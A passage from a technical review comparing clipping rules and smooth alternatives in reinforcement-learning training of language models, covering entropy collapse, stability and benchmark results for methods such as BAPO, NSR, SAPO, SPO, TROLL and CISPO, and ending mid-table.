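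Park and colleagues ran a more controlled test with real rewards. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model one update, copied the model and its optimizer state, and then gave each copy a second update that differed only in the clipping. They then measured each copy's entropy on the same text.

| Clipping in the second update | Change in entropy compared with no clipping |
|---|---|
| Lower boundary only | +0.0005 |
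| Upper boundary only | −0.0016 |
| Both | −0.0009 |

Everything except the clipping was identical, so clipping caused these differences. Entropy loss has other causes too. When the team trained on real rewards without the upper boundary, entropy still fell, because the model was learning to avoid wrong answers.

Higher entropy helps the model find more solutions but doesn't necessarily improve a typical answer. In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with each setting and had it try each problem from four mathematics benchmarks 32 times.

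| Clipping | Problems solved at least once | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both boundaries | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower boundary | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper boundary | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Removing the upper boundary let the model solve more problems at least once, but its average accuracy hardly changed and its results became less consistent. On the MATH500 benchmark, the standard deviation of average accuracy across the three runs was 2 points with both boundaries, 11 without the upper one and 12.5 without the lower one. Spreads that large with only three runs suggest that at least one run went badly each time a boundary was removed. The upper boundary may therefore limit exploration but also protect against occasional failures.

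These opposing effects help explain the relaxation experiments. Removing only the lower boundary for rare tokens eliminates a limit that helps maintain entropy. Removing the upper boundary too lets training reinforce rare tokens in good responses, which can compensate for that loss.

### Boundaries that move during training

*BAPO* adjusts the clipping boundaries to the data at each update. Its premise is that bad responses often dominate the gradient. They are more common early in training, and they contain more tokens because the model writes longer responses to hard problems.

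Before each update, BAPO checks how much of the loss comes from tokens with positive advantages. It starts with boundaries of 0.6 and 1.2. If the positive share is below 40%, it raises the upper boundary in steps of 0.05, which admits more tokens from good responses. If the upper boundary reaches 3 and the share is still too low, BAPO raises the lower boundary in steps of 0.02, up to 0.9, which drops more tokens from bad responses. It stops as soon as the share reaches 40%.

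Averaged over AIME 2024 and 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% with BAPO and 64.2% with GRPO, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.5% with BAPO and 81.7% with GRPO. These gains amount to one or two problems out of 60. The training curves are more relevant to stability. Entropy and gradient size stayed steady with BAPO, and training was also more stable than with GRPO when parts of the same response came from old and new versions of the model. BAPO's boundaries are still hard, and the same token can fall on different sides of them from one update to the next.

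### Is entropy loss a kind of instability?

Clipping can contribute to entropy collapse, which can ruin a run, but this is a separate problem from abrupt updates. In Park and colleagues' controlled test, clipping lowered entropy by less than a thousandth in one update. The damage builds up over hundreds of updates, none of which has to be large or sudden, because the upper boundary keeps excluding the same kind of token.

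The remedies Clip-Higher, DPPO and BAPO all improved on GRPO while keeping a hard cutoff, so the sudden drop from full gradient to none can't have been the main obstacle in those experiments.

A badly placed limit can let through too much of one kind of update and push entropy too high as well as too low. In all five of Qi and colleagues' large setups, GRPO with the raised upper boundary ended up with excessively high entropy, including in the run that collapsed.

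Entropy collapse could plausibly make later updates more abrupt. The jump at the boundary is most likely to disturb training when many tokens cross it together, and that should happen more often once a model's responses have become nearly identical. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments measured how many tokens crossed together as entropy fell.

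## Does the keep-or-drop decision at the boundary destabilize training?

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team tested the cutoff most directly. In *Clipping Bottleneck*, they added random noise either to the size of the updates or to the ratio that determines whether a token is clipped. Training collapsed when the noise was in the ratio, but changed little when it was in the update size. They conclude that the rigid keep-or-drop decision is a key source of instability. But the collapse better supports a different conclusion, and the method they developed from this result still has a jump at the boundary.

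### Four changes to one recipe

The team started from DAPO, with its usual clipping boundaries of 0.8 and 1.28 and no KL penalty, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Each batch got 16 gradient steps, so clipping could apply often. They ran every version three times and compared peak accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Change to DAPO | What it alters | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | About 37% |
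| Advantages of +1 or −1, without normalization | Size of updates | About 38% |
| Noise in the advantage | Size of updates | About 36.8% |
| Noise in the ratio, including when deciding whether to clip | Size and decision | Collapsed |
| Noise in the ratio, except when deciding whether to clip | Meant to alter only size | About 40% |

In all three noisy versions, the noise was a random factor drawn uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token in a good response has a ratio of 1.20, which is inside the upper boundary. When noise is applied to the keep-or-drop decision, a factor of 1.1 raises the ratio to 1.32 and the token loses its gradient. A token at 1.35, which DAPO would drop, keeps its gradient if the factor is 0.9.

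The tests of update size are fairly mild, because a random factor that averages 1 mostly cancels out over thousands of tokens and optimizers such as Adam largely undo any overall change in the gradient's scale. These runs show that 20% noise is harmless, but not that update size is unimportant. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate determined whether some runs collapsed.

### The ordinary decision did not collapse

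DAPO without noise makes the same kind of all-or-nothing decision, and it reached 37% in this comparison without collapsing. Random error in the decision broke training, so the failure isn't evidence against having a hard boundary.

The noise also makes the cutoff more gradual on average. Some tokens in good responses lose their gradients at ratios below 1.28, and some keep them above it. Averaged over the noise, the gradient weight for such tokens stays at 1 up to a ratio of about 1.07, falls continuously to 0.45 at 1.28, and reaches 0 at 1.6.

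The noisy decision still keeps or drops each token, but a batch's total gradient depends mainly on the average. If the jump at the boundary destabilized training, the noisy decision should have helped, but it produced the only collapse of the five.

### How a clipped token gets its gradient back

The 40% result is puzzling at first. Yang and colleagues separate two roles of the ratio, deciding whether to keep a token and determining the size of its update, and they write a token's gradient as

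(1 if the deciding ratio is within the limit, otherwise 0) × ∇(executed ratio · A)

In the best run, the deciding ratio was the true ratio, r, and the executed ratio was r · z. Under this formula, a token past the boundary gets no gradient, whatever the value of z. Yet the team attributes the improvement to "rescued" tokens, which are past the boundary but still get a gradient.

The explanation is the minimum in PPO's objective, which the formula leaves out. With noise only in the executed ratio, the objective for a token past the boundary is

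min( r · z · A, clip(r) · A )

For a token with an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.35, the clipped term is the constant 1.28. If the noise z is 0.9, the unclipped term is 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.215, which is the smaller of the two. It still depends on the policy, so the token gets a gradient, at 0.9 times the usual size. If z is 1.1, the unclipped term is 1.485, so the minimum is the constant and the token gets no gradient. Without noise, the unclipped term is always larger than the constant once the ratio has passed 1.28, so no token can be rescued this way. Yang and colleagues use the same minimum later in the paper to derive the average effect of rescue.

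The run with the supposedly clean decision also let clipped tokens back in at random, under the same condition as the run that collapsed, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of that randomness. In both runs, a token with a ratio of 1.35 regains its gradient when z is below about 0.95.

The difference between the two runs is that noise in the decision sometimes drops tokens inside the boundaries, while noise in the executed ratio never does. The collapse therefore seems to come from dropping tokens that ordinary clipping would have kept.

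Many tokens could have kept or lost their gradient because of noise. In a good response, a token with a ratio of 1.20 would lose its gradient a third of the time. The noise affects a wider range of ratios in bad responses, because a factor close to 0.8 can push any ratio below 1 past the lower boundary. Most ratios are close to 1, so a large share of the tokens in bad responses would have had some chance of being dropped.

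### Which tokens go missing

Dropping tokens at random doesn't necessarily harm training. In *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO while dropping a random half of all tokens and doubling the weight of the rest, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. Over five runs with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on AIME 2024 averaged 24.5%, against 25.7% with every token, and entropy settled at the same level. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 19.0% with half the tokens and 25.9% with all of them, but its runs varied so much that the 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

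Always dropping the second half of each response was more damaging than random dropping. The 8-billion-parameter model then scored 19.0%, and its entropy stayed higher. This removed about as much as random dropping did, but always from the same part of the response, so the average gradient was wrong.

Random noise in the clipping decision also creates a bias, because clipping drops only tokens whose probabilities have moved in the direction of their advantages and doesn't increase the weight of the remaining tokens to compensate.

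Training can collapse after extra clipping even without any noise. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, used DAPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They tightened the lower boundary to remove more tokens whose probabilities had fallen far in bad responses. Training still collapsed, and entropy did not fall.

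They then trained the model on mathematics using only one kind of token at a time. They called a token likely if its probability was at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. This threshold rises as the policy becomes more certain.

| Tokens that kept their gradients | Effect on entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likely tokens in good responses | Decrease | Stable, but soon leveled off |
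| Unlikely tokens in good responses | Increase | Collapsed into random text |
| Likely tokens in bad responses | Increase | Collapsed into random text |
| Unlikely tokens in bad responses | Decrease | Improved early, then collapsed into repetitive or generic text |

Clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens, so changing the keep-or-drop decision can alter the balance between likely and unlikely tokens even if it removes few tokens overall. YSS and colleagues conclude that stability depends on which gradients remain after clipping as well as on how far the policy has moved.

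The sharp drop in entropy in Yang and colleagues' collapsed run is harder to explain, because extra clipping at the lower boundary should raise entropy, as Park and colleagues found. The noise also caused extra clipping at the upper boundary, which tends to lower entropy and may have had the larger effect. Testing this would require adding noise at one boundary at a time.

Too much clipping may also worsen the mismatch between the generating and training software. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that, in mixture-of-experts models, the mismatch grew faster in runs with stronger token-level clipping. It did not grow the same way under similar settings with GSPO, which clips at the response level. This is evidence that clipping does not always protect training, but the experiment varied the amount of clipping, not its abruptness.

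### Rescuing tokens near the boundary

To find out why the executed-ratio noise helped, Yang and colleagues tested its two effects separately. When they applied noise only to tokens that it would bring back inside the boundaries, they got the full improvement and entropy stayed stable. When they applied it only to tokens that it would push outside the boundaries, accuracy did not improve and entropy rose substantially.

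They turned the helpful part into a method called Near-boundary Stochastic Rescue (NSR). It replaces the ratio in the objective with

- r, if r has not passed the boundary;
- r · z, if r has passed the boundary but r · z has not;
- the boundary itself, a constant with no gradient, in all other cases.

Here z is drawn uniformly from 1 − δ to 1 + δ, where the window δ defaults to 0.1. A token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.30 then has a 42% chance of rescue. The chance falls to 24% at a ratio of 1.35 and to zero above 1.28/0.9, or about 1.42. The gradient that rescue restores still pushes the token's probability further from its old value.

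The team tested NSR on three models, leaving the baseline's other settings unchanged. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after adding NSR. AMC is an easier mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model and baseline | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 35.8 → 40.8 | 15.9 → 17.6 | 69.3 → 76.7 | 39.3 → 43.0 |
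| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 37.3 → 43.7 | 27.4 → 31.7 | 71.4 → 74.9 | 52.0 → 53.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, GSPO | 54.2 → 58.7 | 38.4 → 40.5 | 81.7 → 85.1 | 59.0 → 59.2 |

Every score improved, and accuracy rose faster during training. The 8-billion-parameter model also avoided the entropy spike seen with ordinary DAPO. That result is more relevant to stability than the benchmark scores are. All the models come from the Qwen family, and all the rewards came from checked answers.

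NSR also loosens the limit, which could explain some of the gain. With DAPO, tokens can now contribute up to a ratio of 1.42 instead of 1.28. The change is proportionally much larger with GSPO, where the team set δ to 0.001, so the random factor can move a response's ratio by more than the width of the permitted range, 0.9997 to 1.0004. A good response can still contribute up to a ratio of about 1.0014, three and a half times as far from 1 as the usual limit. Yang and colleagues write in their ICML summary that the method "does not broadly relax the safety rule", which describes the DAPO runs better than the GSPO run.

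The paper doesn't include a run with a hard boundary at 1.42, which would have helped separate the two explanations. If such a run had matched NSR, that would have meant the old limit was just too tight.

### The best-scoring rule keeps a jump

The paper compares NSR with rules that have no jump. These rules give tokens beyond the upper boundary u a weight of (u/r)^k, which is 1 at the boundary and falls as the ratio r grows, faster for larger k. A separate version, random admission, keeps or drops tokens with the same random draw as NSR but gives kept tokens the boundary value instead of r · z. The team ran each rule three times on the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 in percent.

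| Rule beyond the boundary | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard clipping | 37.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 1.2 |
| Random admission | 37.7 | 39.6 | 36.3 | 37.8 | 1.7 |
| Smooth decay, k = 2 | 40.5 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 2.1 |
| Smooth decay, k = 3 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 37.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Smooth decay, k = 4 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 2.1 |
| NSR | 42.5 | 39.5 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 1.6 |

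Yang and colleagues describe NSR as soft clipping on average, and its average gradient weight does fade with distance. But it doesn't start at 1. For a positive advantage, the average weight between u and u/(1 − δ) is

( (u/r)² − (1 − δ)² ) / 4δ

With δ = 0.1, the weight drops abruptly from 1 to (1 − 0.81)/0.4 = 0.475 just past the upper boundary, where u/r is almost 1. About half of the random factors are below 1 and keep the token, and those factors average 0.95. At the lower boundary, for tokens in bad responses, the weight drops to 0.525.

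No choice of δ removes the jump, because the weight just past the upper boundary is ½ − δ/4, which is always below one half. For any single token, the jump is also larger than the jump in the average, since the token gets either at least 90% of its gradient or none.

The smooth rules also let through much more of the gradient, as the average weights for a token with a positive advantage show.

| Ratio | Hard clipping | NSR, on average | Smooth decay, k = 3 |
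|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.29 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 1.35 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |

The smooth rules may have scored lower because they keep updating tokens whose probabilities have already changed a lot. Yang and colleagues prefer the explanation that random rescue filters out unreliable gradients, which a smooth rule would keep applying at reduced strength. Testing this would require comparing NSR with a fixed weight that follows its average profile. If the fixed weight did as well, the randomness wouldn't matter.

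The lost signal fits these results best of the three faults that critics find in hard clipping. Every rule that restored some of the signal had a higher mean than hard clipping, whether or not it kept a jump. Removing the jump as well made little visible difference. The smooth rules averaged between 37.7% and 39.0%, and random admission, which keeps a jump, averaged 37.8%. None of the rules supplied a restoring gradient, so the improvement can't have come from that.

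### How much three runs can settle

One more correct answer on AIME 2024 raises a single-attempt score by 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that scores for the same trained model varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when only the evaluation's random seed changed, and it recommends averaging at least ten evaluations. Yang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem, which reduces the standard deviation from the random seed to 1.6 points at most.

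More evaluations don't reduce the variation between training runs. Sang and colleagues' five ordinary GRPO runs, which used the same 7-billion-parameter model and most of the same training problems, had a 95% confidence interval of ±2.7 points around their average on AIME 2024. For this reason, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns against claiming a two-point accuracy gain from one run.

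NSR's advantage over hard clipping is fairly convincing by that standard. Its worst run beat the best hard-clipping run, which would happen by chance one time in twenty if the two rules were equally good. The improvements on the two larger models make chance a less likely explanation. NSR's 1.8-point lead over the best smooth rule is much less certain. The standard error is about 1.3 points, and three of the nine smooth runs beat NSR's worst run.

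The result for random admission is another reason for caution. This method keeps the same tokens as NSR with the same probability, and its gradients for those tokens differ in size from NSR's by no more than about 10%. Yang and colleagues had already found that noise of up to 20% in the size of updates hardly mattered. Yet NSR scored 2.9 points higher than random admission, a larger gap than its lead over the best smooth rule. Either a small change in the rescued gradients matters a great deal, or much of the gap is due to chance.

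The ablation also provides little evidence about collapse, because every run scored above 35%. Hard clipping had the smallest spread in average accuracy, although Yang and colleagues call NSR the most stable rule. NSR was more consistent in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points compared with 3.3 for hard clipping. Estimates of spread from three runs are too rough to rank the rules by stability.

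## How do smooth alternatives to clipping work?

Most proposed replacements for hard clipping change only one line of the training code. Gao and colleagues write GRPO, GSPO and their own replacement as f(r) · A, where only the function f differs. The gradient weight is the slope of f, and smooth alternatives use a function whose slope changes gradually.

These weights multiply a token's ordinary gradient,

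r · A · ∇ log π

which already contains the ratio. Without any limit, a token that has become twice as likely gets twice the push on its log-probability that it had at the start. A weight of 0.5 at that point would only cancel the doubling. This matters most at the extremes. The ratio of a rare token can become very large, which amplifies its gradient, while the ordinary gradient of a token whose probability is falling toward zero fades even without a limit.

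### Sigmoid gates

The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Chen, Diao and colleagues (2022), in *The Sufficiency of Off-Policyness and Soft Clipping*, used it to replace clipping in an algorithm called P3O, which they tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Their function is

f(r) = (4/τ) · σ( τ · (r − 1) )

where τ, the temperature, controls how quickly the curve flattens. The slope of a sigmoid is σ · (1 − σ). The chain rule contributes a factor of τ, which cancels the τ in the denominator, so

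weight = 4p(1 − p), with p = σ( τ · (r − 1) )

At r = 1, p is ½ and the weight is 1 at any temperature, so the first step on a fresh batch is the same as under PPO. As r moves away from 1 in either direction, p approaches 0 or 1 and the weight falls toward 0 without reaching it.

The weight fades slowly. At a temperature of 2, which Chen and colleagues use to illustrate the method, it is still 0.96 at PPO's upper boundary of 1.2 and 0.42 when a token has become twice as likely. On the robot tasks, the largest deviation of a ratio from 1 averaged up to 60 during training, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that good policies lie far outside PPO's range. P3O also subtracts a KL penalty for distance from the old policy. Only this penalty can move a token's probability back toward its old value, because the sigmoid's weight is never negative.

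Gao and colleagues brought the idea to language models in SAPO (soft adaptive policy optimization), which leaves out the KL penalty and uses separate temperatures for positive and negative advantages. At a temperature of 1, the weight is 0.94 at a ratio of 1.5 and 0.79 at 2, and it reaches one half only at about 2.8. Lowering the weight to one half at a ratio of 1.2 would require a temperature of about 8.8. At a temperature of 1, SAPO is therefore smoother and much looser than PPO.

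Tokens with negative advantages get the higher temperature, so their gradients fade sooner. The reason is that these gradients lower the drawn token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) and raise the logits of all the other tokens. Gao and colleagues argue that this mostly promotes irrelevant tokens and destabilizes training, because a vocabulary may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, of which only a few suit any given context. The gradient formula weakens this argument somewhat, because it raises each of the other logits in proportion to that token's current probability, so most of the increase goes to tokens that are already likely.

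The temperature also has a limited effect on tokens with negative advantages. The ratio r can't fall below 0, so at a temperature of 1 their weight never drops below 0.79 as their probability falls. The fall in probability slows mainly because the ordinary gradient is proportional to r, which shrinks as well.

SAPO also resembles GSPO, which clips whole responses. If the token ratios in a response are all close to 1 and don't vary much, the average of SAPO's token weights is close to a single weight that depends on GSPO's ratio for the response. Gao and colleagues bound the error of this approximation by τ²/4 times the variance of the log-ratios within the response, where τ is the temperature. They found that this variance was typically below 0.02, which gives an error of at most 0.005 when τ is 1. When the ratios of a few tokens have moved much further from 1 than the rest, SAPO reduces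 the weight of those tokens only, whereas GSPO may drop the whole response.

SAPO's update resembles GSPO's in form but not in strictness. At s = 1.0005, GSPO with its published boundaries drops a good response entirely, while SAPO at a temperature of 1 gives it a weight that differs from 1 by less than one ten-millionth.

Another weakness of sigmoid gates is their symmetry. They also reduce the gradients of tokens whose probabilities have moved against their advantages, which PPO keeps in full. If a token in a bad response has become five times as likely, SAPO at a temperature of 1 pushes it back down with a weight of only 0.07. Dwyer and colleagues make the related criticism that sigmoids saturate at extreme ratios, so gradients vanish in the same regions where clipping removed them. Wang and colleagues' robot experiments suggest that losing corrective gradients can be serious, since clipping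 failed badly when it applied on both sides. However, SAPO is far gentler than two-sided clipping, and such extreme ratios are uncommon.

### Quadratic penalties

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, start from the problem that PPO's clipping is meant to solve, which is to make r · A as large as possible while keeping r within ε of 1. The answer is 1 + ε for a positive advantage and 1 − ε for a negative one. They then look for a smooth function that peaks exactly there. PPO's objective doesn't qualify, because it is flat beyond the boundary. Their method, SPO, uses

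r · A − ( |A| / 2ε ) · (r − 1)²

Its slope with respect to r is A − |A| · (r − 1)/ε. Dividing by A gives the gradient weight,

weight = 1 − sign(A) · (r − 1)/ε

For a positive advantage and ε = 0.2, the weight falls linearly from 1 at r = 1 to 0 at r = 1.2, then becomes negative. The weight therefore has no jump, and the gradient for every token past the boundary points back toward the boundary.

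The factor |A| keeps the boundary at the same distance from r = 1 for every token. Without it, the penalty would be (r − 1)²/2ε, the peak would be at 1 + A · ε, and a token with three times the advantage could move three times as far. Xie and colleagues also considered a simpler function, −(r − 1 − sign(A) · ε)², which peaks at the right place. However, its slope depends on the advantage only through its sign, so it would push a barely better response as hard as an excellent one.

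Çağatan and colleagues apply SPO's formula to language models under the name CFPO (clipping-free policy optimization). They calculate the penalty for each token and change nothing else in the algorithm, so the method works with GRPO's advantages or with others. A larger advantage pushes a token's probability ratio harder but not further, since the ratio's resting point is 1 ± ε whatever the size of the advantage. Their statement that scaling the penalty by |A| lets larger advantages produce proportionally larger updates therefore holds only for the strength of the push.

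The pull toward the boundary keeps ratios from moving far from 1, at least in simulated robots. Xie and colleagues trained seven-layer policy networks on six tasks and recorded the ratios' largest average deviation from 1 in any batch. It stayed below 0.2 on every task with SPO, but ranged from 113 to more than 4,000 with PPO.

Holding the ratio this way slows training somewhat, since SPO already halves a token's gradient at r = 1.1. A quadratic penalty with the same ε is therefore stricter than clipping both inside and outside the boundary, the opposite of sigmoid gates.

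Rare tokens cause a more serious problem because SPO's weight has no lower limit. The token that rose from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so with ε = 0.2 its weight is 1 − 99/0.2 = −494. The ordinary gradient contributes another factor of 100. The gradient on the token's log-probability would therefore be about 49,000 times as large as it was at the start, to reverse a shift of one percentage point. Yao and colleagues found that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of those sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

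Rounding errors can also make SPO push down a token that it should reinforce. Suppose the generating software gave a token in a good response a probability of 0.001, and the training software gives it 0.002 with the same parameters. If the ratio uses the generating software's value, it is 2 before any training. SPO's weight is then −4, so the first update lowers the token's probability.

### Penalizing the probability shift

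Yao and colleagues trace this to what SPO's penalty measures. Averaged over all the tokens that the old policy might draw, it adds up

|A| · (change in probability)² ÷ old probability

and dividing by the old probability makes any movement of a rare token very expensive. Their method, DRPO (divergence regularized policy optimization), multiplies the penalty by the old probability to cancel the division:

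r · A − ( |A| / 2δ ) · old probability · (r − 1)²

The old probability times (r − 1) is simply the change in the token's probability, so the weight becomes

weight = 1 − sign(A) · (current probability − old probability)/δ

The weight reaches zero when the token's probability has shifted by δ in the direction of its advantage, which is where DPPO would drop the token. Since no probability can change by more than 1, the weight always lies between 1 − 1/δ and 1 + 1/δ. With δ = 0.2, the range is −4 to 6, and the token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 gets a weight of 0.95.

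DRPO therefore does very little to restrain rare tokens, which is by design but is also its weak point. Its bounded weight multiplies the ordinary gradient, which contains the ratio and so can grow without limit. At a ratio of 100 and a weight of 0.95, the update pushes the token's log-probability 95 times as hard as at the start, when the ratio was 1, and it pushes the ratio further from 1.

It is unclear how strict DRPO was in practice. Yao and colleagues report a threshold of 12.5 for both SPO and DRPO. If that number is δ, every DRPO weight was between 0.92 and 1.08, so no token could have reached the limit or had a restoring gradient. The number could instead be the multiplier 1/(2δ), which would make δ 0.04.

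The difference in δ affects how to read one of their tests. They combined DPPO's full weight inside its limit with DRPO's weight outside it, and this hybrid did about as well as DRPO. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from pulling tokens back once they are past the limit. With δ = 0.04 and DPPO's limit of 0.15, the hybrid's weight would jump from 1 to −2.75 at the boundary, a larger jump than in hard clipping. The hybrid's good performance would then be strong evidence that the jump does little harm. With δ = 12.5, the weight would only drop from 1 to 0.99, so the hybrid would have almost no limit.

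### Probability smoothing

Dwyer and colleagues borrowed their method from label smoothing, a technique that makes classifiers less overconfident by blending the correct answer with a small share of all the others. PSPO (probability smoothing policy optimization) blends the current policy with the old one before computing the ratio. With a share α of the old policy, the smoothed ratio is

( (1 − α) · current probability + α · old probability ) ÷ old probability = (1 − α) · r + α

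PSPO multiplies this by the advantage and uses no clipping. The second term, α · A, is a constant and has no gradient. The first gives

weight = 1 − α

for every token, at every ratio and for either sign of the advantage.

So PSPO in effect multiplies the unclipped gradient by a constant. With plain gradient steps, α = 0.2 has the same effect as removing clipping and lowering the learning rate by 20%. With Adam, which largely undoes overall changes in the gradient's scale, the rescaling should have almost no effect. It can still make a small difference by changing the balance with any other term in the loss, such as a KL penalty (which Dwyer and colleagues set to zero). It can also bring a gradient just under the cap on its norm.

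They anticipate this objection and reject it, arguing that blending also pulls the policy toward the old one, which creates a soft trust region. They prove that the smoothed policy's total variation distance from the old policy is 1 − α times the unsmoothed policy's. The proof is correct, but the smoothed policy exists only inside the loss. The unsmoothed policy generates the next batch, and nothing in the loss responds to how far it has moved. With α = 0.2, if the unsmoothed policy drifts by 0.5 in total variation, the smoothed policy drifts by 0.4, and the gradient weight remains 0.8.

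PSPO experiments are therefore best understood as tests of training without clipping. Good results may show that clipping was unnecessary in those runs, but they can't show that a soft limit works better than a hard one.

### Projection onto a KL limit

The methods so far use only the probability of the token that the old policy drew. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth et al., 2025) instead limits how far the whole next-token distribution can move from the old policy's. At each position, it measures the KL divergence of the current distribution from the old one. If the divergence exceeds a limit, it replaces the current distribution in the loss with the closest one that satisfies the limit.

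That projected distribution has a simple form. Each token's probability is proportional to

(old probability)^(η/(η+1)) · (current probability)^(1/(η+1))

which is a weighted geometric average of the two policies. A larger η moves the result closer to the old policy, and a short numerical search finds the η that brings the divergence exactly to the limit.

Suppose the old policy gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the current policy gives them 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the KL limit is 0.05. The divergence is about 0.20, which exceeds the limit, so TROLL projects the current policy back to it. The search gives η ≈ 1.27, which makes the projected probabilities about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. The ratio for "yes" falls from 1.6 to 1.3.

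TROLL can also detect changes that PPO misses. In the three-token example, PPO clipped nothing even though the probability of "maybe" fell from 0.20 to 0.0001. The KL divergence in the direction TROLL uses is about 0.25, so TROLL would project the distribution.

The objective for each token is

projected ratio · A − α · KL(current policy, projected policy)

In the second term, the training software treats the projected policy as a fixed target, so the gradient pulls the model toward it. Becker and colleagues set the penalty strength α to 1 throughout. This α is unrelated to PSPO's blending share.

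Projection only partly preserves the gradients that clipping would cut, although Becker and colleagues stress that it preserves them. The projected policy is always exactly at the limit, so the first term can reward moving along the limit but not further out. In the example, if the current policy raises "yes" from 0.80 to 0.85 and lowers the other two tokens in proportion, its projected probability rises only from 0.651 to 0.653. With just two possible tokens, it wouldn't rise at all, so the projected ratio would be constant beyond the limit, like the clipped ratio in PPO.

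For a simple push on one token, the weight from the first term therefore falls abruptly from 1 to nearly 0 at the limit, much as it does under hard clipping. The second term adds a restoring gradient that starts at zero and grows with distance past the limit. TROLL is a smooth alternative mainly in that tokens past the limit still receive a gradient, although the gradient changes abruptly at the limit itself.

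TROLL's other drawback is that it takes extra computation and more than a one-line code change. The Qwen3 vocabulary has 151,936 entries, and storing all of them for every position in every response would take far too much memory. Becker and colleagues keep only the most likely tokens needed to reach 99.999% of the probability, up to 64, plus the drawn token. Usually 5 to 10 tokens are enough. Few positions exceed the limit, so the search runs rarely. The extra time and memory are modest and depend on the size of the vocabulary, not the size of the model, so they matter less for large models.

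### Keeping the gradient of clipped tokens

CISPO comes from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax on one of its reasoning models. It caps the ratio but takes the gradient from a different part of the formula:

capped r · A · log π

The training software treats the capped ratio as a fixed number, a device called stop-gradient. The gradient comes from log π instead of the ratio, so it survives the cap, which only limits how strongly the ratio can amplify it. For a ratio above the cap 1 + ε, the push on the token's log-probability is (1 + ε) · A, compared with r · A in the ordinary gradient. Hence

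weight = (1 + ε)/r

With a cap of 1.2, the weight is 0.99 at a ratio of 1.21, 0.8 at 1.5 and 0.6 at 2.

*Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weight for good responses in GPPO (gradient-preserving clipping policy optimization). The paper gives two objections to clipping. Tokens with unusually high ratios often come at points where the model is uncertain and reconsiders its reasoning, so dropping them discourages exploration. When clipping drops tokens from bad responses, the model also has to repeat similar mistakes before it can learn from them.

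GPPO keeps PPO's minimum and multiplies the clipping boundary by r divided by a copy of r that is treated as a constant when computing gradients. This fraction always equals 1, so it doesn't change the objective's value, but it gives the boundary a nonzero gradient.

GPPO and CISPO differ for tokens whose probabilities have moved against their advantages. If a token in a bad response has become five times as likely, GPPO keeps its full gradient, as PPO does. CISPO caps the probability ratio at 1.2 regardless of the advantage, which reduces the corrective gradient to 1.2/5, or 0.24, of its full size.

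The weight never reaches zero in either method, so training keeps pushing up the probability of a token in a good response, however far it has already risen. The cap doesn't define a distance at which the policy should stop, but it still affects stability. When MiniMax extended M1's training to longer responses, the later parts of the text began to turn into gibberish. The team lowered the cap in response, but it also tightened the cap on the gradient's norm, changed how it averaged the loss and stopped repetitive responses early. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company still uses CISPO for its newer models.

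### What happens as a probability nears zero

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From log π to π*, identify a danger on the other side, where training pushes down tokens from bad responses. Below the lower boundary of 0.8, GPPO holds the push on the log-probability at 0.8 · A. But a change in log-probability is a proportional change, so

∇ log π = ∇π ÷ π

and a constant weight on the left means a weight of 0.8/π on the gradient of the probability itself. That grows without limit as π approaches zero. Fu and colleagues make the same criticism of CISPO and call this divergence the root of training collapse.

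Su and colleagues say that GPPO's gradients remain bounded, which is true of the gradient with respect to a token's logit. The weight on the probability's gradient diverges, but the resulting push on the logit is never more than 0.8 times the size of the advantage, so no single update explodes. The problem is that this push stays equally strong as the token becomes less likely, whereas an ordinary gradient weakens.

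Fu and colleagues' DGPO (decoupled gradient policy optimization) gradually reduces the weight beyond both clipping boundaries. If r is the ratio, the weight is (r/0.8)ⁿ for a bad token below the lower boundary and (1.2/r)^(1/m) for a good one above the upper boundary, where n and m are whole numbers. Both expressions equal 1 at the boundary, so the weight doesn't jump there. Yang and colleagues tested the same form above the upper boundary with faster decay.

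The next table shows how strongly the gradient pushes down the log-probability of a token with an advantage of −1, measured as the gradient weight times r.

| Rule | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 |
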